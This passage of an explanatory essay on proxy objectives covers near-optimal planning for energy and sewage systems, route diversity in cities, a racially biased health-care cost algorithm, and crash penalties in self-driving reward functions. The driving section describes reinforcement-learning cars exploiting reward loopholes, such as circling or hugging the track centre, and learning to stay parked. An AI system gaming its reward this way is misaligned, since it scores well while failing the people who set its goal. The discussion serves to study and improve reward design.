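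The prices in the model may also turn out wrong, and then a plan that was nearly the cheapest may no longer be. Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, include this in the search. They use a measure called regret:

regret = (cost of the plan − lowest cost possible in that future) ÷ lowest cost possible in that future

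If a plan costs €103 million and the cheapest plan made with knowledge of the future would have cost €100 million, the first plan's regret is 3%. Schricker and colleagues accept a plan only if its regret stays within a set limit in every future they consider.

For an industrial energy system in Germany with uncertain energy and carbon prices, plans that were optimal for one future had a regret of up to 30.9% in another. The most cautious plan's regret never exceeded 2.2%. Allowing slightly more regret widened the choices considerably. At a limit of 3.5%, the ranges for how much of each technology to build were already about 60% as wide as at 10%.

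Seen this way, the gap Trutnevyte found is the regret for Britain. The German result suggests that wrong guesses about prices can produce a gap of that size without political influence, although it concerns a factory's energy supply, a much smaller system than a country's.

Schricker and colleagues also found that much of the width of their ranges came from surplus capacity, which the company would build in addition to other equipment and hardly use. A wide range for heat pumps, for example, may partly mean that the budget could cover some that would sit idle. Anyone reporting such ranges should distinguish equipment that would replace something else from equipment that would hardly be used.

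### Near-fastest routes in 56 cities

The same search works for roads, with minutes in place of money. In the first example of a driver and two school gates, the 22-minute route is 10% slower than the fastest one, so a search with a 10% allowance would find it even without data about schools. The driver could then choose it because of the schools or for any other reason.

Cornacchia, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Framework for Quantifying Route Diversification in Road Networks*, measured how many such alternatives drivers have in 56 cities. For each trip, their algorithm finds the fastest route, adds 10% to the travel time of every road segment on it, and searches again. The 20-minute route past the gates would score 22 minutes after one such penalty and 24.2 after two, at which point the 22-minute route would win. The algorithm looks for up to ten routes this way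 and keeps those whose real travel time is within 30% of the fastest. It then calculates

route diversity = number of routes kept × (1 − their average overlap)

Ten routes that share no roads would score 10. A single route scores 0.

One 24 km trip in Mumbai had six routes within the limit but scored only 2.18, which implies an average overlap of about 64%. A trip of the same length in Tokyo scored 9. Tokyo also had the highest typical score of any city (8.7) and Mumbai the lowest (5.3). Rome scored 6.4, with a marked dip 10 to 12 km from the centre, where almost every fast route uses the ring road.

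Among trips with scores near 0, 12.5% were severely congested, compared with 2.2% of trips with scores near 10. This correlation doesn't show that having few alternatives causes congestion, since central districts may have both for other reasons. Cornacchia and colleagues propose lowering speed limits on motorways and other major roads to encourage more varied routes. In their simulations, a 30% reduction raised the average city's score by about 0.5 and added two minutes to the average trip.

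Part of that gain comes from how they define an alternative. Suppose a motorway route takes 20 minutes and a back road takes 28. The cutoff for an alternative is 26 minutes, so the back road doesn't count. If a lower speed limit makes the motorway route take 22 minutes, the cutoff rises to 28.6 and the back road now counts, although it is no faster than before. The people who live on it may also prefer drivers to stay on the motorway. Cornacchia and colleagues acknowledge that major roads protect local streets by concentrating traffic, and question whether more diversity is always desirable.

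### What the search can miss

A search for alternatives can only find plans that the model can represent. Trutnevyte's model did not include locations, so its 500 alternatives could not differ in where the power stations stood, which is often what local people care about most. It also took electricity demand as given, which ruled out any plan for using less. The sewage model could put plants only at 12 listed sites, so it could not consider another site that a resident might have suggested.

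The results also depend on how the search defines "different". In the sewage study, the search found four plans with an allowance of 5% but only three with 10%, although every plan within the smaller limit is also within the larger one. The search stops once every possible plant and sewer has appeared in some plan, and the larger allowance let it cover them all in fewer plans. Raising the allowance to 20% again produced three plans, the last with a plant at all 12 sites. Chang and colleagues also note that their measures ignore distance, so moving a plant to the next street counts the same as moving it across the region.

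Trutnevyte used random searches instead, which tended to find plans that spent the whole allowance. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025), a study of importing fuels and chemicals made with renewable electricity, warns that methods which produce only a handful of alternatives can miss important ones. It maps the outer boundary of all plans within 10% of the lowest cost, then fills in the space between. Filling in the space works because, in a model where costs and constraints are linear, any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. In the example above, combining half of the all-wind plan with half of the all-solar plan would cost €5,100. Blending does not work for the sewage plants, because half a plant at each of two sites would still incur both plants' fixed costs. Even in linear models, a complete map becomes impractical with many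 variables, so Schricker and colleagues search where their map is least certain and calculate how much they could still be missing.

### Who chooses, and from which list

The method gives no rule for choosing among the plans. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) combines it with multi-criteria decision analysis, in which people score plans on several criteria and say how much each criterion matters. This brings back the weights, but people now set them while looking at actual plans. Near-optimal plans can also inform arguments about fairness. According to *G-ORACLE* (2026), Sasse and Trutnevyte used them to examine how much cost efficiency a country gives up for a more equal distribution between regions.

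Whoever prepares the shortlist has a good deal of power. If a search produces 500 plans and an official shows the public four, the official can leave out the ones a ministry dislikes and still truthfully describe those four as nearly optimal. Publishing the full set and the rule for selecting from it would make this harder.

The size of the allowance is a political choice too. A 10% allowance for the sewage system came to $191,000 a year, which households would have had to pay. Trutnevyte cites interviews in Switzerland in which people accepted a 30% higher total cost for an energy system that met other goals, such as protecting the environment or relying less on imports. People may accept a smaller increase when they actually have to pay it.

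## Health-care cost as a stand-in for health need

An energy planner minimises cost because somebody has to pay it. American hospitals and insurers have used cost as a proxy for how much medical help a person will need.

Many health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complicated illnesses, offering dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to pick out the patients likely to benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used products, without naming its maker. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

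The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. Total cost was its target variable, the quantity that a model learns to predict. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme. The software referred the rest of the top 45% to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

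The algorithm ranked patients by predicted cost, and a higher predicted cost gave a patient a better chance of extra help. It was not designed to reduce spending. The problem was that it predicted cost when the hospital wanted to know who would be ill.

Cost was an understandable choice, because sicker people cost more on average and the programme was partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries also judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

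### Equal scores, unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital. They also had the algorithm's inputs, target variable and scores, which outsiders rarely get for a commercial product.

The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. A count of conditions doesn't measure their severity, so they also compared laboratory tests and blood pressure readings. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Earlier medical studies suggest that the difference in blood pressure alone would raise the death rate by 7.6%, and the difference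 in blood sugar would raise it by 30%.

To see how this affected who got help, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced a White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the next two candidates were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation swapped patients according to the illnesses they turned out to have. A real algorithm has to predict those illnesses, so 46.5% measures the gap and is not a forecast of what better software would achieve.

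### Two patients with the same illnesses

Suppose patients A and B have the same five chronic conditions, and C has three. A and C live near a clinic and can take time off work. B works shifts, has no car and misses many appointments.

| Last year | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Clinic visits | $3,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Specialist visits | $3,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
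| Medicines | $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total cost | $8,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |

If next year's costs are like last year's, even an algorithm that predicts costs perfectly will rank A first, C second and B third. A programme with two places will take A and C, although B is sicker than C and has been getting less care.

Obermeyer and colleagues found in the hospital's records that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

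The study could not determine why, but earlier research suggests several reasons. Poorer patients have more trouble with transport, child care and time off work, even when they have insurance. Discrimination and distrust of doctors may also play a part. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

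### Why accurate predictions hid the fault

A common test of a risk score is calibration, which asks whether people with the same score go on to have the same outcome. For two groups, the score passes if, at every score,

average outcome for Black patients = average outcome for White patients

Black and White patients with similar scores had similar health-care costs the following year. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm predicted cost, as its makers had trained it to do. The racial disparity appeared only when the researchers compared patients' illness instead of their costs.

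Simple arithmetic shows how both results can hold. Suppose that the health system spends an average of $2,000 on each chronic condition in one group of patients and $1,600 in another. If the score is an accurate prediction of cost, then

number of conditions = score ÷ spending per condition

At a score of $8,000, patients in the first group have four conditions and patients in the second have five. A check on costs shows no error, because both figures are $8,000. A more powerful algorithm would not help, because it would only predict the difference in spending more accurately.

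Comparing average scores would also have wrongly suggested that Black patients were treated favourably. Black patients at the hospital had 58% more active chronic conditions than White patients, but their average costs were only 12% higher and their average score was only slightly higher.

Giving the algorithm more information can even make the problem worse. Suppose two patients had the same medical bills last year, but one lives two hours from the nearest clinic. That patient was probably sicker, since people who live far away tend to seek less care for the same illness. Next year, that patient will probably need more care than the other but may well cost less, because the clinic is still two hours away. Adding distance to the model would then make it better at predicting cost but worse at predicting need.

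*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves a general version of this, with arrests as a proxy for crime as its main example. Leaving an input out of a model improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike in all the other inputs, that input goes with a higher value of the proxy but a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the model's prediction changes in proportion to that input.

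### Three target variables compared

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own, changing only the target variable. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

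| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Selecting patients by predicted illness instead of predicted total cost nearly doubled the share who were Black. The patients selected by illness accounted for a smaller share of total spending than those selected by cost, but almost the same share of avoidable costs.

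According to the evidence Obermeyer and colleagues cite, care management lowers some costs, mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, but increases spending on primary care and help at home. So even a hospital that aimed only to save money would have reason to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs. The model that predicted avoidable costs identified more avoidable spending, and more illness, than the total-cost model.

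Doctors had the final say on many patients, but there is no clear evidence that they corrected the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have produced 26.9%. A doctor who sees one referred patient at a time cannot easily notice that a sicker patient never reached the list.

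### The manufacturer's response

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

The researchers suggested keeping the same patients, inputs and training process but replacing the target variable with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The change cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The test used existing records, so it shows that the scores matched illness much better, but not that anyone's health improved.

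### How convenient targets get chosen

Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost summarises a person's health needs very efficiently, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning. Insurance databases have no comparable column for health.

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they choose target variables. In textbooks, researchers define what they want to measure, design a measure and then collect data. Most of the interviewees started with the data they already had and looked for something in it that would do. They weighed validity, meaning whether the target captures what they really want to know, against four other considerations:

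- how accurately a model could predict the target
- how simple it was to explain and maintain
- whether other institutions would have the same data
- how much time and money it would take to obtain

The interviewees were stricter about accuracy than about validity. Several had firm cut-offs for accuracy, and one used an AU-ROC of 0.7 to decide whether to go ahead with a project. AU-ROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Validity has no single measure like this, and interviewees accepted less of it when that made a project simpler or cheaper.

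One interviewee wanted to predict complications of diabetes and first chose heart disease as the target. That proved hard to predict, so the interviewee switched to kidney function, which was closely related to blood tests already among the inputs. The project was meant to demonstrate a new method, and the interviewee would have been more careful with a model meant for a clinic.

Developers also commonly copied a choice from an earlier project. The developer of an essay-marking tool adopted the most prominent accuracy measure in the field and got a model that almost never awarded the top mark. Some students submitted 30 or more attempts, trying to get it.

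Cost does well on every consideration except validity, and the actuaries' evaluation offered a precedent. These two reasons probably explain much of cost's appeal, though the interviews don't show how the manufacturer in the 2019 study made its choice. The interview sample was also small and came from the researchers' own professional networks.

The interviewees were careful. One went through 20 to 30 rounds of revisions with vets to define animal diseases. Another abandoned an accurate model for coeliac disease because the clinic wanted to use it on everyone, but doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill.

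### Auditing a score

Some of the researchers later turned their method into a guide for hospitals, insurers and regulators. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, recommend roughly the following steps:

1. List every algorithm the organisation uses, including simple scoring rules, and make a senior person responsible for the list.
2. For each one, write down the ideal target, which is what the people making the decision need to know, and the actual target, which is the variable the algorithm predicts.
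3. Sort patients into bands by score, such as tenths. In each band, compare the average of the ideal target between groups, for example by race, language or region.
4. If people with the same score have different needs, retrain the algorithm on a variable closer to the ideal target and repeat the comparison. If that fails, consider other data or stop using the algorithm.
5. Keep records of each algorithm's purpose and performance, repeat the audits regularly and give staff a safe way to report concerns.

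Finding out what an algorithm actually predicts may take some work. In the *Playbook*'s example, a hospital team calls its software a "risk engine" and, when asked what it predicts, answers "risk". The software's actual target, costs over the next year, appears only in the developer's promotional material.

The same guide lists other mismatches. Emergency departments want to know who needs immediate attention, but a standard triage score partly reflects how many resources staff expect a patient to use. Clinics that predict missed appointments want to identify people who choose not to come, but their records also include people who couldn't get there.

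Auditors can do all this without seeing inside the algorithm. Brookings points out that they need only its scores from the company, which doesn't have to reveal trade secrets. They also need a measure of the ideal target for the same patients, though a small sample may be enough. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a method that compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as targets using 1,024 records, about 3% of those available.

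Averages can hide errors even when the target is right. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 2019 case using artificial data that Obermeyer and colleagues had published to protect patients' privacy. Modenesi and colleagues converted the cost score into a prediction of chronic illness and sorted the records into groups with similar predictors of illness.

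The score showed no detectable error overall because it predicted too little illness for the sickest third of the records and too much for the rest, and the two errors cancelled out. Black patients were over-represented in the sickest third, and within that third the score erred by different amounts for Black and White patients. Correcting the score for very sick people in general would therefore help Black patients, but would not remove the whole gap.

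### Cost-based scores in 2026

It is unclear how many health systems still select patients by predicted cost. Modenesi and colleagues write that health systems use commercial algorithms to fill care management programmes, but the only figure they give is the 2019 estimate of 200 million people. They do not say how many current algorithms predict cost.

The 2019 study ended with a plan to build better health measures into a future version of the manufacturer's algorithm, but this is not evidence that other companies did the same. Eight of the largest US health insurers declined to comment on the study when Scientific American contacted them. A hospital can check its own software by asking the supplier for the exact target variable.

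Predicting cost is still legitimate for other purposes. Insurers need to predict spending to set premiums or reserves. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes such uses from deciding who would benefit from more care, for which predicted spending alone may be the wrong criterion.

### Records of illness have gaps too

Predicting illness instead of cost does not entirely remove the problem of access. The *Playbook* concedes that patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, and that nobody knows the blood pressure of someone who never comes in. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* mentions a stroke model in which colon cancer screening and sinusitis helped predict strokes. These have little to do with the risk of a stroke, but they identify people who use a lot of health care.

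Missing diagnoses would probably make the 2019 finding an underestimate. If the records missed one in ten chronic conditions among Black patients and none among White patients, the true average for Black patients at the threshold would be 5.3 instead of 4.8, and the average for White patients would still be 3.8. The direction of the error is less certain for blood tests, because doctors may order them mainly for patients who already seem ill.

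The objection applies more strongly to the retrained algorithm. A model that learns from recorded conditions will give low scores to people whose illnesses nobody has recorded, who may have the worst access to care. If places in the programme depended on diagnoses, clinics would also have a reason to record more of them, as Goodhart's law predicts.

Using several measures of health reduces the risk that one faulty measure determines the result, and some gaps in the data can be filled. One organisation working with the *Playbook* team wanted to find people with poorly controlled diabetes. A model trained on all patients would treat those without a blood sugar test as if their levels were normal. The organisation instead trained its model only on people with test results, used it to predict levels for everyone else, and planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients at highest risk.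 Early results suggested that these patients were disproportionately people of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods.

Even a perfect measure of illness would not show who would gain most from the programme. Extra appointments may help someone with two poorly controlled conditions much more than someone whose disease is far advanced, although health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most.

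*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from education of how much results can vary. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, using data to advise students raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. A Wisconsin system that predicted which pupils would drop out appears to have had little or no effect. A care programme with more suitable patients than places could choose patients by lottery and compare how those admitted fare with those who are not. That would measure the programme's benefit directly, which neither costs nor diagnoses can do.

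## How many crashes a self-driving car's reward function accepts

The hospital software in the 2019 study went wrong because its target left out illness. A self-driving car's objective can include both reaching the destination and avoiding crashes, and still go badly wrong if it weights them badly.

Many research cars learn to drive by reinforcement learning, in which a program drives in a simulator and adjusts its behaviour to collect more points from a reward function. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the usual reward function as a weighted sum of attributes such as safety, efficiency and comfort. If a reward function gives 100 points for arriving and takes away 10 for each crash, a car that arrives once and crashes nine times finishes 10 points ahead of a car that stays parked.

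### Nine reward functions

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning conferences and journals, and studied ten in detail. Only one of the ten described its task completely, so they wrote to the researchers for the missing details.

For nine of these papers, the total score could be estimated for a successful drive, for a drive that goes well until a crash halfway, and for a car that never leaves its parking space. In the tenth, a crash appeared to be impossible. Each function has its own scale, so scores are comparable only within a row.

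| Task | Crash halfway | Staying parked | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving, CARLA simulator's own example | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving, learning partly by imitation | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Town driving along a precomputed path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
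| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Seven of the nine reward functions score the crash higher than staying parked. All nine came from research systems, and one is for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Without that one, six of eight score the crash higher. The scores are estimates, and where a paper did not give the trip length, Knox and colleagues usually assumed 1 km. The crash score for the crowd task is recalculated from the paper's formula. The paper prints −515.71, but its later results fit −2,342.

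The weights explain most of these results. CARLA's function gives one point per metre of progress and, as Knox and colleagues describe it, takes away 0.00002 points for a crash that wrecks the car completely, so a wreck cancels out 0.02 mm of progress. The roundabout function takes away 10 points for a crash but gives about 49 points a second for driving at 5 metres per second, so the penalty equals about a fifth of a second of driving. The function with a separate motion planner takes away 50 points for a crash, but a parked car loses thousands for failing to reach the desired speed.

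A crash also ends the drive, so the car can earn no more points. This discourages crashing somewhat even when the penalty is tiny, but less so as the car nears its destination. Under CARLA's function, a crash halfway forfeits about 500 points, and one in the last metre almost none.

### Finding the indifference point

Preferring a parked car to a certain crash is a very low standard. A stricter test asks how much risk of a crash the function will accept. Its indifference point is the level of risk at which it rates a gamble and a safe option equally. Here the gamble is to drive, with a probability *p* of arriving and 1 − *p* of crashing, and the safe option is to stay parked:

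*p* × score for arriving + (1 − *p*) × score for crashing = score for staying parked

With 100 points for arriving, −10 for a crash and 0 for staying parked, this becomes 100*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 0, so *p* is 1/11. The function accepts ten crashes for every arrival. If a trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, those eleven drives cover 10 + (10 × 5) = 60 km, which is one crash every 6 km. When staying parked scores 0, the general formula is

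km per crash = (crash penalty ÷ points for arriving + 0.5) × length of trip

The table keeps the 100 points and the 10 km trip and changes only the penalty.

| Crash penalty | Share of drives that may end in a crash | Km per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 6 |
| 100 | 50% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 105 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1,005 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.001% | about 1,000,000 |

To require a million kilometres per crash, the crash penalty must be about 10 million, which equals the reward for 100,000 arrivals. A designer who picks round numbers by feel is unlikely to choose a penalty that large.

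For the two functions that scored parking above crashing, Knox and colleagues calculated *p*, the success rate at which driving and parking score the same on average. The junction function gives 1 point for getting across, takes away 10 for a crash and subtracts a little for time, so a successful crossing scores 0.8 and a crash scores −10.1. A car that never moves runs out of time and loses 1 point, so *p* = (−1 + 10.1) ÷ (0.8 + 10.1), or about 0.83. The function therefore accepts one crash for every five successful crossings, or one every 110 m, since each crossing is only about 20 m long. For the crowd task, *p* is about 0.96, which is equivalent to a crash every 1.02 km.

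They compared these distances with the rates of police-reported crashes among American drivers. Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds crash most often per kilometre and people in their fifties least. To estimate the rate for a drunk 16–17-year-old, they multiplied the teenage rate by 37, the increase in risk they took from a study of drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. This implies about 2,000 km per crash, compared with 75,000 km for a sober teenager. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions, the one for driving through a crowd, would accept a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

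The comparison is rough because drivers don't report every bump to the police, while a simulator may count any contact, and because a crowd or a junction is harder to drive through than an average kilometre of road. These differences could explain part of the 2,000-fold gap, but hardly all of it.

The indifference point also doesn't predict how often the car will crash. Even with a penalty of 10, the function gives a higher score for fewer crashes, and a car trained on it may drive safely where doing so loses it no points. The weights matter when safety takes time. Suppose the function also subtracts 0.1 points per second, and the car is waiting to pull out at a junction. A crash would lose it 110 points, the penalty of 10 plus the 100 it would no longer earn for arriving. Pulling into a gap with a 1% risk of a crash therefore loses 1.1 points on average, the same as waiting 11 seconds, so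 the car will take the gap if it would otherwise wait longer than that. With a penalty of 10 million, it would accept a risk of only about one in nine million to save 11 seconds.

Knox and colleagues suggest avoiding arbitrary points by stating the objective in money, and point out that governments already value small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. But an objective in dollars needs the same test. Suppose, with invented figures, that a 10 km trip is worth $20, that one crash in 200 kills somebody, and that the objective includes only deaths. The average crash then costs $58,000, and the function accepts one every 29,000 km. This is much stricter than any of the nine functions, but it still accepts more frequent crashes than the sober teenager has. Adding injuries and repairs would make it stricter.

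### Other ways to check a reward function

The indifference point is one of eight checks in the paper. The comparison between crashing and staying parked is a simpler one, which Knox and colleagues call a check of preference orderings. The designer picks two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way and checks whether the reward function ranks them that way too. This takes a few minutes of arithmetic and no training. If the rankings differ, the function has a flaw, which is probably serious if people feel strongly about the ranking.

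Missing attributes are harder to find because they leave no trace in the formula. Knox and colleagues list eight kinds of attribute that a driving objective might need:

- progress to the destination
- time spent driving
- collisions
- obeying the law
- fuel
- wear on the vehicle
- the passengers' experience
- effects on the world outside the vehicle

The crowd function has terms for time, acceleration and collisions, but none for traffic law. Its collision term is also too crude, because it penalises hitting a pedestrian no more than hitting a wall at the same speed. The function for town driving by imitation gives a penalty of 100 points for hitting a pedestrian and 100 points for every tenth of a second in the opposite lane, so one second in that lane carries ten times the penalty for hitting a person. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) likewise argues that the simplified safety terms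 in earlier work fail to capture the complexity of real driving.

Even progress is hard to define. If the score is the proportion of the route completed, a taxi that always stops halfway averages 0.5, and so does one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Most passengers would much prefer the second taxi, because they can make other plans when it cancels.

Redundant attributes count the same thing twice, as when a crash penalty and a repair term both include damage to the car. Suppose a designer sets the crash penalty at 1,000 points, including 200 for damage to the car, and then adds a repair term that subtracts another 200. The total penalty is now 1,200 points, and damage to the car makes up a third of it instead of a fifth. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the crash penalty into harm to people, harm to other objects and repairs, then keeping repairs in only one term.

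A loophole is a way to score well without doing what the designer wanted. If a car earns points for moving forward and loses none for going back, it can keep scoring by driving in circles and never arrive. When a trained car does something odd, the designer can score the actual drive and then the same drive without the odd behaviour. If the actual drive is worse but scores higher, the reward function encourages that behaviour. The review found no disastrous loopholes, but it did find a mild one in the racing game. The function rewarded the car for staying in the centre of the track, so it did that instead of taking the fastest line.

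Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used terms of this kind, which reward a method of driving instead of a result. One function penalises every lane change, even one that would move the car away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Changing lanes less may go with good driving in general, but it is a proxy and therefore subject to Goodhart's law.

The way researchers write these functions may explain why they have no disastrous loopholes. All eight research teams that described their process had tuned the weights or the attributes by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This catches faults that show up during testing, but it fits the function to one learning algorithm, one simulator and one length of training, and the function may encourage quite different behaviour elsewhere. It also makes the weights hard to interpret. Designers may have chosen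 a crash penalty of 10 only because the car learned well with it, and had no reason to ask how many crashes it would justify. Knox and colleagues accept changes to the function when watching the car teaches the designer something new about what people want from a drive.

### Would a heavy penalty teach the car to stay parked?

A beginner crashes constantly. If each crash costs 10 million points, the program may soon learn that driving is a mistake, stop moving and never improve. Researchers therefore have a practical reason for light penalties. A car that arrives with probability *q* gains from driving, on average, only if the penalty is below

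100 × *q* ÷ (1 − *q*)

A beginner that completes one drive in five will stop driving once the penalty exceeds 25. A car that completes 999 drives in 1,000 will keep driving until the penalty exceeds 99,900. At the full penalty of 10 million, a car will drive only if it completes at least about 99,999 drives in 100,000.

Knox and colleagues reply that a light penalty is a training tool and should not define good driving. The designer should settle the true penalty first, then start training with a smaller one and raise it to the true value as the car improves. Alternatively, the car can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well. The formula supports their point that no single light penalty is right, because how large a penalty a learner can handle depends on how well it drives. They did not test either method on a reward function that passes their checks, and they list that as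 future work.

Recent systems also try to prevent excessive caution by rewarding progress separately. *SafeAlign-VLA* (2026) includes a term that equals 1 if the car's planned path ends at a safe reference point and falls towards 0 as the endpoint gets further from it. A parked car earns little from this term unless the safe point is close by. Other added rewards can encourage excessive caution. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) mentions bonuses for each moment without a collision, which a parked car would also receive.

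The basic form of these reward functions has changed little since the 2021 review. The function in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds points for distance and speed, subtracts points for straying from the centre of the lane, and ends with a bonus for success or a penalty for a crash. Whether it would pass the tests above depends on the size of these rewards and penalties.

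### Scoring agreement with people's rankings

The check of preference orderings gives a yes or no for each pair of drives. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, a group that includes Knox, turned it into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. People compare pairs of outcomes, and the researcher checks how the reward function ranks the same pairs. If there are no ties,

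coefficient = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) ÷ all pairs

In the driving example, a successful drive scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option, driving with a 10% chance of crashing, scores (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 50) = 4 on average. The function therefore ranks this gamble above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The other five pairs of options are ranked the same way by both. The coefficient, which runs from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for complete agreement, is therefore (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

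The result depends heavily on which outcomes people rank. Without the gamble, the three remaining pairs all agree and the same function scores a perfect 1, although it would accept a crash on one drive in six. The coefficient also weights every pair equally. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, so a single reversal would leave the score at 0.96 even if it concerned people's lives. For a car, it makes sense to include gambles with small risks of a crash and to examine each disagreement as well as the overall score.

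Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning, who chose between reward functions for a simple game about finding food and water. In 65% of their choices without the coefficient and 93% with it, they picked the function that produced better play. The "expert" ranking they had to match came from the game's built-in measure of success, and self-driving cars have no equivalent measure.

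In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Programs trained on the resulting reward functions landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the designer had seen the coefficient, and in 20% if not. With five or six people in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The study shows that the coefficient can help people find weights, but it assumed that the eight attributes were sufficient, so it did not test whether the coefficient reveals missing ones. Participants who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, and the researchers then developed a method that learns the weights directly from people's preferences.

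The number of comparisons matters too. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, rankings of 12 drives through the simple game gave nearly the same results as rankings of 1,200. But in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which used a realistic racing game, the coefficient predicted preferences comfortably better than chance only after about 100 comparisons. Those preferences came from an AI model that interprets images, so the number might be higher or lower with human preferences.

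### How current benchmarks weigh a crash

Researchers now often rate driving software with the Predictive Driver Model Score, which judges plans for the next four seconds of driving. *WorldLens* (2025) gives the formula with its default weights:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

Each item runs from 0 to 1, and "time to collision" measures whether the car keeps a safe margin. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that failing any one of the multiplied items makes the whole score zero, while a high value on one of the other items can offset a low value on another. A car that stands still safely scores 7/12, or 0.58, and a car that crashes scores 0, so the score ranks the two correctly.

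The score does less well on the test of indifference points. The benchmark averages it over many scenes, so a program that drives perfectly in 60% of them and crashes in the rest averages 0.60, which beats standing still. In a more realistic comparison, a cautious program makes 80% of the possible progress and a bolder one makes 90%, both with full marks for margin and comfort. They score 0.917 and 0.958 per scene. The bolder program could crash in one scene out of 25, or once every 100 seconds, and still have the higher average. A crash removes at most one scene's points, so multiplying by zero is not an absolute ban on crashes.

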